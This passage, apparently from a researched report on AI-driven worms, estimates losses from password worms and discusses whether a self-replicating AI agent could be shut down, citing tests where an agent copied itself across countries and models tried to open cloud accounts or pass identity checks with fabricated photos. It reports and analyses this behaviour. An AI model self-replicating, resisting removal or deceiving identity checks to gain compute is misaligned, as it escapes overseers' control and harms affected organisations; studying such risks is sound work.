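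Losses in the Lloyd's scenarios average $315,000 to $340,000 per infected company, so a worm would have to do that much damage at about 3,000 companies to cause $1 billion in losses. That is one company for every 170 machines in a botnet of half a million. Large companies lose far more. The eight in the NotPetya study lost an average of $225 million each, and five losses of that size would exceed $1 billion.

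Nobody has measured how many devices with weak passwords lead into networks where one administrator's login works on most machines. A password worm that stays on home devices probably causes losses in the millions of dollars, not counting damage from its traffic floods or fraud routed through the devices. One that gets into a few thousand companies and destroys their data could cost billions. The first estimate is based on Mirai and Hajime, while the second is based on a single precedent that also used an exploit stolen from a government.

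### Copies that nobody can switch off

Some people worry less about an AI worm's peak damage than about whether anyone could ever get rid of it. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains that once an AI has copied itself to other machines, cleaning one of them no longer stops it. In one of Palisade Research's tests, an agent left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. According to The Decoder, the team said shutting down such an agent would be a jurisdictional nightmare.

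Earlier worms also lacked a central off switch. Hajime had no central server, and Conficker was still on nearly a million machines after six years. At Conficker's rate of decline, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. Conficker did little after its operators abandoned it, because it needed their instructions, but an agent with its own model could keep choosing targets by itself.

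Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of infected machines would not stop their worm, because the remaining copies could share the work and break into the cleaned machines again. This claim is too strong, because disabling the five machines that counted as able to run the model would leave the other copies with no model to use.

A worm without an off switch still dies out if its copies disappear faster than they reproduce. If 10,000 copies lasted a week each on average, and each infected an average of 0.5 new machines in that time, the number would fall to a single copy in a little over four months. Until the last copy is gone, the outbreak could start again, for example if somebody published a new flaw that gave the agent more targets. A handful of surviving copies would add little to the harm from traffic floods or lost files, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants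 the agent gone for good.

An agent might also survive on rented computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests in which models try to open a cloud account or pass an identity check with a fabricated photograph. Cleaning up cameras and routers would not remove copies on rented servers, though the company that owns the servers could close the account.

There is little evidence on whether a self-replicating agent would persist, because no published experiment has followed one for months while people tried to remove it. Watkins, an expert quoted by Live Science, considers self-replication "probably less urgent" for now than ransomware or stolen credentials, but a sign of where those threats are heading. That seems right for the next outbreak of a password worm, in which traffic floods and break-ins at companies would do most of the damage whether or not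 a few copies survived.
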